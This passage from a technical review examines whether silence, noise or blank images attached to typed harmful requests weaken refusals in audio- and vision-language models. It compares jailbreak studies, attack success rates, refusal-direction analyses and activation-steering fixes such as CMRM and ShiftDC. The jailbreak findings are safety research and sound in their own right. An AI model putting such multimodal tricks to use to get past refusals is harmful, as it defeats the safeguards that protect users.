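The plots also don't show how clips affect harmless questions, because the researchers attached clips only to harmful ones. We therefore can't tell from the plots whether silence mixes the two kinds of question or moves them together and leaves the boundary between them intact, in which case the model could still tell them apart.

A later experiment supports the connection between the last position and refusal. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, calculated how the last hidden state changes when a model refuses. They used 700 harmful spoken questions and 700 harmless rewrites. Qwen-Audio would not refuse the harmful questions unprompted, so they added a typed instruction to refuse. They then subtracted the average state for the harmless questions from the average for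 the refusals.

From this difference they kept the components that raise the score of "I", the usual first word of "I'm sorry". They fine-tuned the model to move harmful questions along the resulting vector and harmless ones the opposite way. In Qwen-Audio, the share of harmful responses to spoken questions fell from 56.65% to 7.54%, while refusals of harmless questions rose only from 1.14% to 2.51%. Keeping fewer components weakened the effect. With 12.5% of them instead of about 51%, the share of harmful responses was 21.14%.

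This makes the last position a sensible place to look for an effect of silence. But the researchers changed the model's weights and attached no uninformative clips, so the result does not test silence. Simply training Qwen-Audio to begin its answers to harmful questions with "I" lowered the harmful share almost as far, to 7.60%, although the model then refused 7.83% of harmless questions.

### Measuring the shift where the answer begins

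A stronger test of the researchers' explanation would compare the hidden state at the final text position with and without the clip. This position must come after both the question and the audio, so that its state can reflect both. For question i, let d_i be the activation shift at this position in a chosen layer, and r̂ the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The component of the shift along the refusal direction is

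$$c_i = d_i \cdot \hat r$$

If lost refusals explain the rise in harmful answers, c_i should be clearly negative for Qwen2-Audio, meaning that the clip moved questions towards the harmless side. It should be close to zero for clips that have little effect on compliance. Researchers could also compare the score of "I" with the scores of other first words, at least for Qwen2-Audio, whose refusals often start with "I".

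The measurements should then predict compliance for each question. Yang and colleagues have 15 responses per question for every clip condition, so they could compare each question's shift with the change in how often the model answered it harmfully. Agreement across 350 questions would be much better evidence than a match between a few clusters and a few overall rates.

The analysis would also need each question's starting score along the refusal direction. A clip might lower every score by the same amount but change the model's response only to questions it was already close to answering. The size of the shift would then not correlate with the change in compliance, even though the shift caused it. The score after adding the clip, or the starting score and the shift together, would be a better predictor.

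Even a strong correlation could have another cause, such as the clip disturbing many parts of the hidden state at once. Researchers would need to test whether reversing this component restores refusal.

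## Other tests of unoptimised audio on harmful requests

Few other researchers have attached meaningless audio to typed harmful requests. Their results are mostly side checks in studies of stronger attacks, and none includes a proper comparison with and without the audio.

### Random noise on prompts that SALMONN had refused

Gupta and colleagues mainly studied optimised audio, but they also attached random noise to typed harmful prompts for SALMONN-7B. The model gave toxic output for 8% of the prompts. They conclude that random noise is occasionally enough to override the model's safety training.

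The full set has 140 harmful prompts in seven equal categories. The 8% comes from a plot that covers only the 60 prompts in the three categories about hateful language. Five toxic responses out of 60 would be 8.3%. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 18%. The result also seems to come from a single noise clip.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether SALMONN stopped refusing. The judge, a language model named Mixtral, had to label every response "Toxic" or "Refused", and its instructions counted false claims and political opinions as toxic. An irrelevant answer would count as a refusal if it was harmless and as toxic if it contained a factual error. The researchers also checked the labels by hand, but SALMONN goes off topic so often that the lack of a label for irrelevant answers still matters.

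The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. Because Vicuna often fails to refuse, the test included only prompts that the model had declined. The starting rate of toxic responses was therefore zero, and any change in the model's behaviour could only raise it. If the model's answers vary between attempts, repeating the same prompts without a clip would also produce some toxic responses.

The Monash results for the same model, with typed questions and no audio, give a rough idea of how many questions that get no harmful answer on a first attempt would get one on a second. SALMONN-7B answered harmfully on 24.00% of attempts and at least once in five attempts for 32.76% of questions. These figures fit a simple case in which about 33 of every 100 questions have a 73% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt and the others have none. If all 100 questions were asked once, about 76 would get no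 harmful answer, and about nine of those 76 would be questions that SALMONN-7B usually answers harmfully. On a second attempt, between six and seven of the nine would get a harmful answer, or about 8.5% of the 76.

This is almost the same as the rate with noise, although no clip is involved. Other distributions of the chances across questions that fit the same two rates give lower results, down to about 3%. The estimate is approximate because the two studies used different questions, and Gupta and colleagues kept only prompts that the model declined, not every prompt it failed to answer harmfully. It also assumes random sampling. If they used greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, a repeated prompt would get the same answer and the five toxic responses would be due to the noise. The paper does not give the decoding settings or report a second run without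 audio, so the 8% can't be attributed to the noise with any confidence.

Other results in the paper also suggest that a few toxic responses may appear with almost any clip. When the researchers played two of their optimised music clips through a speaker and recorded them with a phone, the attack success rate fell to 5% (three of 60 prompts). The re-recorded clips may have kept some of their effect, but they did no better than plain noise.

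### Silence and the word "you"

Silence was a poor starting point for optimisation. Over 1,000 rounds, the attack success rate never exceeded 10% for the clip that began as silence, but passed 30% for one that began as random noise. Unoptimised noise did nearly as well as the clip that began as silence did at its best. This is consistent with the Monash finding that noise affected SALMONN more than silence did, but neither number has a control.

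Gupta and colleagues also recorded how Whisper transcribed each clip during optimisation. It transcribed the silent clip as "you" throughout. They suggest that optimisation may need some initial structure in the sound.

A simpler explanation for the failure may be that the optimisation barely changed the silent clip. The energy in a spectrogram depends on the square of the signal, and the slope of a square is zero at zero, so a method that adjusts a waveform by following slopes would have little or no slope to follow from a waveform of zeros. If so, the failure is better evidence about the optimisation method than about how silence affects refusal.

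SALMONN uses the vectors from Whisper's encoder. The word "you" in the transcription came from Whisper's decoder, a separate network trained to write text, so the transcription doesn't show that SALMONN's backbone received that word. A decoder with nothing to transcribe could plausibly default to a short, common word, but Whisper produced one here despite being trained with a no-speech marker. The encoder's vectors for silence evidently don't always lead Whisper to output nothing, even though they were designed for that system. A language model that receives the same vectors through a connector may be no better at treating them as no input.

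### One second of silence with typed requests

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, gave 246 typed harmful requests to 12 audio-language models. Six of the models required audio in this set-up, so the researchers attached one second of digital silence to each typed request. They also tested the same requests as synthetic speech:

| Model | Typed request with silence | Spoken request |
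|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Freeze-Omni | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| VITA-1.0 | 12.6% | 41.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.2% | 38.6% |

GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as harmful. Its judgments agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 180 responses to spoken requests and audio attacks (Cohen's kappa 0.97). All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling should not affect these rates.

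The researchers did not run these six models without the silent clip, so the table can't show whether silence raised or lowered compliance. However, GPT-4o-Audio answered only two of the 246 requests harmfully with silence attached, so silence can't have added more than 0.8 percentage points to its rate. A large increase from short silence is therefore very unlikely for that model. This is the only result of its kind for a commercial model.

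The limit is much looser for the other models. Judging by the estimates above, the largest rise in Qwen-Audio's per-attempt rate in the Monash experiment was probably between 6 and 12 points. The 12.6% for either VITA model could include a rise of that size. The one-second audio is also shorter than any clip in the Monash experiment.

For SALMONN-13B, the 38.2% with silence is close to the 38.86% per attempt that Yang and colleagues measured with typed questions alone. The studies used different questions, judges and decoding settings, so the match may be a coincidence. The comparison still shows that SALMONN can run without audio and that the need for a silent clip can depend on the software around a model. Some results described as "text-only" may therefore include silence, unless the researchers say otherwise.

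LLaMA-Omni answered 58.9% of spoken requests harmfully, but only 9.6% of typed requests accompanied by silent audio. Both inputs contained audio, so the presence of a clip alone can't explain the high rate for speech. The model apparently fails to apply its refusals to spoken requests. A longer or noisier clip might have a stronger effect.

Peng and colleagues also plotted LLaMA-Omni's last-layer hidden states with t-SNE. Harmful and harmless typed requests formed separate groups, while spoken ones formed a single cluster. If the typed requests in these plots carried the silent clip, as they did in the main experiment, then silence did not mix harmful and harmless requests in this model, which the Monash plots did not settle.

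The other six models, including Qwen2-Audio (6.9%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (4.1%), received typed requests without a silent clip. Repeating the test on them with one would be a simple way to isolate the clip's effect, since greedy decoding would rule out random sampling as a cause of any changed answers.

### Noise over a spoken request

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) converted 246 harmful questions to speech and added uniform random noise to the recordings, limited to 25/255, about a tenth of a waveform's usual maximum. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni had an attack success rate of 0.0% with the noise, the same as with clean speech. The researchers conclude that these models are resilient to random noise. Optimised noise raised the rates to 79.47% and 91.69% respectively.

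This does not contradict the Monash results, because noise over a spoken request changes different things from noise beside a typed one:

| | Noise added to a spoken request | Noise attached to a typed request |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same speech without noise | The same text without a clip |
| The request itself | Harder to hear | Unchanged |
| Number of audio positions | Unchanged | Rises from zero |
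| Text markers around the audio | Unchanged | May be added |

In the spoken test, the request is already audio before the researchers add noise, so any effect of having audio in the prompt is present both with and without the noise and cancels out. The typed test measures that effect together with any effect of the noise itself. Loud noise over speech can also lower the attack success rate by making the request unintelligible, which can't happen to typed text. Other researchers have used random noise as a defence because it can disrupt the pattern of an optimised attack.

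The zeros in *SPIRIT* may also be partly due to its scoring. Djanibekov and colleagues define success as producing a target response, which for each question is a sentence agreeing to help, so a harmful answer with a different opening might not count. Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of requests in clean speech, while *SPIRIT* reports none for the same model. The two studies also used different questions and voices, but a measure that gives zero for this model may be too strict to detect a small effect of noise.

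Later work also adds silence and noise to spoken requests. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests, using speech without typed text. One attack made 20 altered versions of each recording, with changes such as added noise, padding with silence, reverberation or a different speed. The attack counted as successful if any version got a harmful answer.

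The average attack success rate was 22.3%, compared with 7.1% for the original recordings. The 22.3% combines several kinds of change, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of silence or noise. It is also between the best of 20 attempts and a single attempt, so repeated sampling could explain part of the difference, as it could in the SALMONN test.

### Newer models

No published test appears to compare typed harmful requests with and without an uninformative audio clip on Qwen2.5-Omni or its successors, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, Mistral's Voxtral, or any version of Gemini. The GPT-4o-Audio result comes from a preview version released in December 2024, and no similar test seems to exist for later GPT audio models.

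The closest results for Qwen2.5-Omni come from the fine-tuning study by Yang and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses on 13.09% of attempts with typed questions, 10.0% with spoken questions and a typed instruction, and 8.63% with speech alone. None of these conditions used silence or noise.

The typed rate may not be a plain baseline either, because the researchers probably put the words "The audio content is:" before each question for Qwen2.5-Omni. The study's typed rate for Qwen-Audio, 19.49%, is the rate from the earlier test that used this wording. Still, Qwen2.5-Omni fell far short of refusing every request in all three conditions, so a clip could raise or lower the rate.

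Benchmarks that combine several kinds of input don't show how silent or unrelated audio affects a model's response to a typed harmful request. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) describes a case in which MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused a typed request for content degrading people of a particular gender, but gave detailed harmful steps when it received an image of text, synthetic speech and typed instructions together. The audio in that case was speech generated from text rather than a silent or unrelated clip.

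## Irrelevant audio attached to maths and science questions

Li and colleagues gave each model the same typed questions with and without an audio clip, a comparison that most tests on harmful requests lack. The questions had known answers and were harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse. The results show how much an irrelevant clip disturbs a model's answers in general. That disturbance could explain some of the rise in harmful answers, even if the clip has no specific effect on refusal.

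### Six models and three kinds of clip

The questions came from three standard test sets. GSM8K has 1,319 arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge has 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from anatomy to abstract algebra.

The six open models were newer than those in the Monash experiment: Qwen2.5-Omni (3 billion and 7 billion parameters), Phi-4-multimodal, Voxtral-Mini (3 billion), Voxtral-Small (24 billion) and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The two Voxtral models sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and the other four used greedy decoding.

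Each question came with no audio, five seconds of silence, five seconds of Gaussian noise, or a real recording from FSD50K, a collection of music, environmental sounds and sound effects. The noise was at −40 dBFS, which means its amplitude was about a hundredth of the maximum an audio file can hold. It was far quieter than the loudest noise in the Monash experiment.

The researchers report accuracy and the influence rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes from right to wrong or wrong to right when a clip is present. They credit the idea to *When Audio and Text Disagree*, in which Wang, Deng and colleagues studied clips that contradict the text.

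Irrelevant audio changed some answers in all six models. Accuracy usually fell a little, but the influence rate, which is the share of answers that changed, was much larger than the fall. Silence and noise had similar effects, and real recordings sometimes had stronger ones. The effects were larger on MMLU than on the other two test sets.

### Why accuracy hides most of the changes

Accuracy counts only the difference between answers lost and answers gained. If *d* answers out of *N* change from right to wrong and *r* change from wrong to right, then

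$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{d+r}{N}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{r-d}{N}$$

When *d* and *r* are equal, accuracy stays the same however many answers change. This happened when Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered GSM8K questions with silence attached. Its accuracy was 79.15% with and without the clip, but 134 answers (10.16%) changed, 67 from right to wrong and 67 from wrong to right.

The two equations also give the number of changes in each direction for other published results:

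| Model, clip and test set | Accuracy without and with the clip | Influence rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, silence, GSM8K | 79.15%, 79.15% | 10.16% | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, silence, ARC-Challenge | 77.82%, 77.65% | 9.04% | 54 | 52 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, silence, GSM8K | 81.20%, 80.21% | 12.96% | 92 | 79 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, silence, ARC-Challenge | 78.84%, 76.28% | 15.70% | 107 | 77 |
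| Phi-4-multimodal, noise, ARC-Challenge | 78.84%, 74.40% | 16.55% | 123 | 71 |

When noise accompanied the science questions, Phi-4-multimodal's answers changed from right to wrong much more often than from wrong to right. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The noise therefore made this model worse at answering these questions. Silence, in contrast, mostly changed which questions Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got right.

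Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) later found the same contrast in *Selective Listening*, where they attached FSD50K recordings to all the ARC-Challenge and MMLU questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 67.42% to 67.58%, although about 1,660 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-multimodal lost 168 correct answers on ARC-Challenge and gained 96, almost the same ratio of losses to gains as with noise in the earlier study.

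### Duration, loudness and model size

Li and colleagues also varied the length and loudness of the clips on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. They tried silence and noise lasting 1, 5, 10 and 30 seconds. Longer clips lowered accuracy and raised the influence rate. They then kept the noise at five seconds and raised its level from −60 to −40 and −20 dBFS, a tenfold increase in amplitude at each step. Louder noise had a stronger effect.

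The loudness test helps rule out formatting as the only cause, because clips of the same length should differ only in the values of their audio vectors.

However, the presence of a clip seems to matter more than its type. When the researchers compared silence directly with noise, 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong. Adding either clip to a question without audio changed about 10%. The pattern was similar on ARC-Challenge, and weaker in Phi-4-multimodal:

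| Model and test set | No clip to silence | No clip to noise | Silence to noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 10.16% | 9.63% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 9.04% | 10.07% | 4.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, GSM8K | 12.96% | 14.40% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 15.70% | 16.55% | 11.3% |

Some of the effect probably comes from features that silence and noise share, such as the extra positions and markers they add to the input. SALMONN behaved differently in the Monash experiment, where noise affected it more than silence did, but some of that noise was also much louder.

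Larger models in the same family were less sensitive to irrelevant audio. In the study by Sun and colleagues, real recordings changed the correctness of 8.19% of ARC-Challenge answers in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 11.77% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

This may be because larger models have fewer close decisions. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the clips mainly changed answers that the model was already close to getting wrong. Sun and colleagues measured how far the right answer's score was ahead before they added a clip. The lead was 0.21 for questions that then changed from right to wrong, compared with 3.74 for similar questions that stayed right. The strength of the activity in the late audio layers was almost the same in both groups.

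### The missing comparison between two runs without audio

Li and colleagues do not report how often answers changed between two runs without audio, so their influence rates include any changes that would have happened without the clip. The Voxtral models sampled their answers, so some of their answers were bound to change even without audio.

Even greedy decoding does not always give the same answer twice. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other prompts the software processes at the same time, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If two next tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Attaching a clip makes the prompt longer and could change the order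 of these calculations, so some answers might change even if the sound itself had no effect.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in text models, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 maths problems had a standard deviation of 0.83 percentage points, or about four questions. With 32-bit precision, the variation almost disappeared.

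As with the clips, the spread in accuracy understates the number of changed answers. If changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, any two of those runs would have to differ on about 34 of the 500 problems, or 7%, to produce this spread. This estimate is rough, and Li and colleagues probably had less variation if they kept the same hardware throughout. But 7% is close enough to their influence rates of about 10% that they needed to measure the baseline.

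Even so, the clips probably had an effect of their own. Rounding errors shouldn't increase steadily with the loudness of noise. Also, 5.7% of answers changed between silence and noise, so ordinary variation probably accounts for at most about half of the 10% that changed when Qwen2.5-Omni-3B received a clip. The share could be higher, because the software may process two prompts with clips of equal length more similarly than a prompt with a clip and one without.

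Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence by keeping the clip but reducing the output of one late layer in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's audio encoder to a quarter of its normal strength. The influence rate on ARC-Challenge fell from 8.19% to 6.14%, so signals from the encoder caused some of the changes. The remaining 6.14% could come from the weakened audio, the formatting or ordinary variation. The study's confidence intervals do not account for variation between random seeds or software systems.

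The baseline matters even more for the temperature results. Li and colleagues found that the influence rate on GSM8K rose sharply with temperature in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-multimodal, and concluded that random sampling amplifies the effect of irrelevant audio. But a higher temperature also makes two runs without audio differ more, so the influence rate would rise even if the clips had no effect. Better evidence for their conclusion is that, as temperature rose, accuracy fell more steeply with a clip than without one.

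Two runs without a clip would be enough to measure a baseline influence rate for the audio experiments. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) did a similar test on text models in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran the models ten times under settings that should have given identical results, and measured how often the final answer was the same in every run.

### An instruction and a majority vote

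Li and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the effect of irrelevant audio. The first was to put an instruction before each question: "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information." The second was to generate eight answers at a temperature of 0.5 and take the most common one. They compared each method with its own results without audio. The ranges below cover silence, noise and real recordings:

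| Model and test set | Influence rate with no remedy | With the instruction | With eight votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 9.63–10.16% | 10.54–11.68% | 4.32–5.76% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 9.04–11.43% | 8.02–10.84% | 5.55–6.91% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, GSM8K | 12.96–14.63% | 13.65–15.39% | 6.37–7.20% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 15.70–16.55% | 11.01–12.63% | 10.75–12.80% |

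The instruction lowered the influence rate in all six conditions on ARC-Challenge but raised it in five of the six on GSM8K. It lets the model decide whether the audio is useful rather than telling it to ignore the clip.

The instruction worked especially badly when Sun and colleagues attached unrelated speech to MMLU questions. The speech changed the correctness of 13.65% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers without the instruction and 20.05% with it. With the instruction, 1,880 answers went from right to wrong and 936 from wrong to right. The mention of audio may have led the model to look for useful information in the speech, but the researchers did not test this.

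Voting was more reliable, roughly halving the influence rate on GSM8K and reducing it by 21% to 41% on ARC-Challenge. Sun and colleagues also found that voting lowered rates in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, although answering took seven to nine times as long.

A majority vote removes much of the random variation between answers, including variation unrelated to audio, so the lower influence rate does not necessarily mean that the clip had less effect. Phi-4-multimodal's results on ARC-Challenge suggest that a harmful effect remained. With voting, noise lowered its accuracy from 83.70% to 77.39%, a fall of 6.31 points, compared with 4.44 points without voting. The fall was larger with voting because the number of wrong answers that became right dropped from 71 to 33, while the number of right answers that became wrong dropped only from 123 to 107.

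### How random changes could raise compliance

None of these questions gave the models a reason to refuse, so the results don't directly show how irrelevant audio affects responses to harmful requests. When a model refuses most requests, random changes to its responses can raise the compliance rate because there are more refusals than answers to reverse, as in the earlier calculation for Qwen-Audio.

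If *c* is the original compliance rate and a clip flips a share *f* of the decisions at random, the new rate is

$$c' = c(1-f) + (1-c)f = c + f(1-2c)$$

If 5% of decisions flipped at random, a model that complied with 5% of harmful requests would comply with 9.5%. One that complied with 95% would fall to 90.5%, and one that complied with half would not change on average. Random changes can therefore look like lost safety in a model that usually refuses. When given only typed questions, all four models in the Monash experiment gave harmful responses on fewer than half of their attempts, so random flips would be expected to raise the rate for each of them.

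But the formula assumes that every decision is equally likely to flip, and the maths results don't fit that. Silence changed 6.4% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's right answers (67 of 1,044) and 24.4% of its wrong ones (67 of 275). If each answer had been equally likely to change, accuracy would have fallen by about 6 points instead of staying the same. On ARC-Challenge, noise lowered Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy to 74.40%, while the formula predicts about 69.3%.

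If refusals behaved like the answers in the silence test, many individual decisions would change, but a model that complied with 5% of harmful requests would still comply with 5%. Repeated sampling also leaves the average rate unchanged, because each request keeps the same chance of a harmful answer. A clip that didn't favour compliance could raise the rate only by making the model's decisions more random, so that it sometimes answered requests it had nearly always refused.

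A study of text models suggests that a disturbance with no obvious bias towards refusing or complying can still make decisions less safe more often than it makes them safer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether the other prompts in a batch affected a model's refusals. It found no overall effect, but 28 of the 31 decisions that flipped became less safe. A model that refused 90% of requests would produce about that ratio if every decision were equally likely to flip. However, 31 flips are too few to be conclusive, and the study could confirm that prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

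### Separating random changes from weaker refusal

To find out which kind of change a clip causes, researchers could run each harmful request twice without audio and once with a clip, then count the changes from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal. The second run without audio would show how many changes to expect without a clip. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) pairs requests similarly for blank images, changing only whether an image is present.

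Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gives an idea of how large that baseline might be. He ran 876 harmful prompts five times each on four text models, using greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts did not get the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) every time. His averages imply that any two runs would disagree on roughly 2% to 6% of prompts. Some of this variation came from the language model that labelled the responses, which occasionally gave different labels to identical text.

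Counting changes in each direction is not enough on its own. In a model that refuses most harmful requests, both random flips and weaker refusal can produce more changes towards compliance. Testing harmless borderline requests as well would help to distinguish them. These are requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. If the model answers most of them, random flips should cause more refusals, while a general weakening of refusal should cause fewer:

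| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless borderline requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| No clip | 5% | 80% |
| A clip that flips 5% of decisions at random | 9.5% | 77% |
| A clip that weakens refusal | More than 5% | More than 80% |

The numbers are invented, but the directions follow from the formula. A clip could also make it harder for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Like random flips, this might lead to more answers to harmful requests and more refusals of harmless ones.

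Repeating the test would show whether the same requests change each time. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for text models given irrelevant context. It splits repeated runs into two halves and correlates each question's change in one half with its change in the other. The correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90 across models and test sets, so some changes are highly repeatable and others are mostly noise. A high correlation for audio would rule out random sampling as the main cause, although repeatable changes could still differ in direction from one request to another.

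It would also help to know how consistently the model refuses each request without a clip. Larsen collected 20 responses to each prompt across different temperatures and random seeds, and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 got the same label. By this measure, 89.3% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. If a clip mainly produced answers to requests like the copyright ones, general instability could explain the result. That explanation would be less likely if the model began to answer requests it had refused in every run without audio.

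## Blank images and the loss of refusal in vision-language models

Research on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, closely parallels the claim that a meaningless clip moves a question away from the inputs covered by safety training. In 2024, several groups found that a blank image, such as a white canvas, could lead these models to answer harmful typed requests that they would otherwise refuse. Some researchers then edited the models' hidden states to restore the refusals, which goes further than the plots in the Monash audio study.

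### Five versions of the same request

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave three models the same harmful requests in five forms. The models were the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, and ShareGPT4V. All three join the CLIP image encoder to Vicuna, the text model on which SALMONN is also built.

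Their main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged the responses. The table gives the share it judged unsafe:

| Input | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Request with its original image | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |
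| Request with the original image plus random noise | 57.21% | 32.88% | 55.29% |
| Request with a caption in place of the image | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Request alone | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |

The last row and the blank-image row differ only in whether an image is present. In LLaVA-7B, adding a blank image raised the unsafe rate by about 55 percentage points, and using the original picture instead raised it by fewer than five more. In LLaVA-13B, the blank image raised the unsafe rate more than the original picture did. The presence of a picture therefore mattered much more than its content.

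The caption describes in words roughly the same information as the original image. It raised the unsafe rate by less than four points in every model, so neither the information in the picture nor unnecessary material in itself explains the large increase. However, a caption is much shorter than an image, which takes up 576 positions in LLaVA's input, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of length. The noisy image is a weaker control than the blank one because some of the original picture may remain visible.

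The weights are the same in all five conditions, so damage from multimodal training can't explain the differences by itself. Liu and colleagues ran the text-only conditions on the language model inside LLaVA, after its training with images, although they describe these conditions as tests of the backbone. To measure the effect of that training, researchers also need to test the original text model. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024) includes this test, with separate conditions for the original backbone and for the multimodal model with no image, a blank image and a harmful image.

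LLaVA-7B refused nearly all the VLSafe requests without an image, so a loss of refusals would be easier to detect than it was with SALMONN in the Monash experiment. However, the sample sizes differ between conditions. LLaVA-7B's percentages fit 17 unsafe responses out of 888 for text alone and 505 out of 888 for the blank image, but 683 out of 1,110 for the original image. The researchers had set aside a fifth of the requests for another purpose and apparently left them out of some conditions. This can't explain the 55-point gap between text alone and the blank image, but it makes the small differences between types of image less reliable.

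Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 330 jailbreak prompts that people had written to get around refusals. Blank images raised the unsafe rate from 12.73% to 23.94% in LLaVA-7B, from 3.03% to 16.29% in LLaVA-13B and from 10.23% to 23.86% in ShareGPT4V. Captions lowered the rate in all three models. Extra text can therefore also raise or lower compliance.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to plot the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. Prompts with any kind of image formed a separate group from those without one. This plot avoids the averaging problem that may affect the audio plots, but it shows only that an image changes the final state, not that this change causes the lost refusals.

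### Adding back the difference

To test for a causal link, Liu and colleagues tried to undo the shift with a method called CMRM. They ran each request alone and with a meaningless image, then added the difference to the hidden state for the real image:

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{meaningless}})$$

Here α sets the strength of the correction. They applied it at the last position in every layer. (The paper's final formula has the opposite sign, which would push the states farther from text. Its plots show them moving closer, so this is probably a misprint.)

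A separate correction for each request lowered LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15% with the original images and from 56.87% to 1.24% with blank ones. Its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points.

The result for blank images is less informative than it looks. If the meaningless image in the formula is the same blank image that accompanies the request, the first and last terms cancel when α is 1. The corrected state is then the state for the text alone, so it's unsurprising that the model refuses about as often as it does without an image. The result confirms that the lost refusals depend on something that reaches the last position, but it doesn't show which part of the shift matters.

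Other groups had much less success with CMRM. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that it lowered the average unsafe rate of a LLaVA model from 50.4% to 45.2%, while the text-only rate was 12.4%. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, found that it lowered LLaVA-7B's attack success rate on HADES, a set of harmful requests with related images, only from 77.3% to 73.8%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of visual skills, fell by more than half. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and many of their images depicted harmful things, unlike those in VLSafe. Still, the near-complete recovery that Liu and colleagues reported doesn't hold in general.

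### Removing only the safety component

CMRM adds back the whole difference between text and a meaningless image. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents ShiftDC, which removes only the part of the shift that lies along a safety direction, to restore refusal while keeping the information the model has drawn from the image.

The method first needs a safety direction for each layer. Zou and colleagues calculated it from last-position hidden states for text-only prompts, in the same way as the refusal direction but with the sign reversed:

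$$s = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}})$$

A shift along s therefore moves a prompt towards the harmless average.

When a user sends a request with an image, the model first writes a caption for the image. The software then runs the request with the image and again with the caption in its place. Subtracting the second hidden state from the first gives the activation shift:

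$$m = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}$$

It splits this shift into a part along the safety direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$m_{\text{safety}} = \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s, \qquad m_{\text{rest}} = m - m_{\text{safety}}$$

Finally, it subtracts the safety part and passes the corrected state to the next layer:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{image}} - m_{\text{safety}} = h_{\text{caption}} + m_{\text{rest}}$$

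In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the harmful prompts averaged (5, 4) and the harmless ones (2, 0), so s is (−3, −4), with a squared length of 25. Suppose a harmful request with a caption has the state (5, 4), and replacing the caption with an image moves it to (6, −3). The shift m is (1, −7), and its dot product with s is −3 + 28 = 25. Dividing by 25 gives 1, so the safety part of m is (−3, −4) and the remainder is (4, −3).

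Before the correction, the state (6, −3) scores 1.2 along the refusal direction, the same as the harmless average. Subtracting the safety part gives (9, 1), which scores 6.2, the same as the harmful average. The correction leaves the rest of the image's effect in place, so the state doesn't return to (5, 4). In general, ShiftDC gives the prompt exactly the safety score it would have had with the caption.

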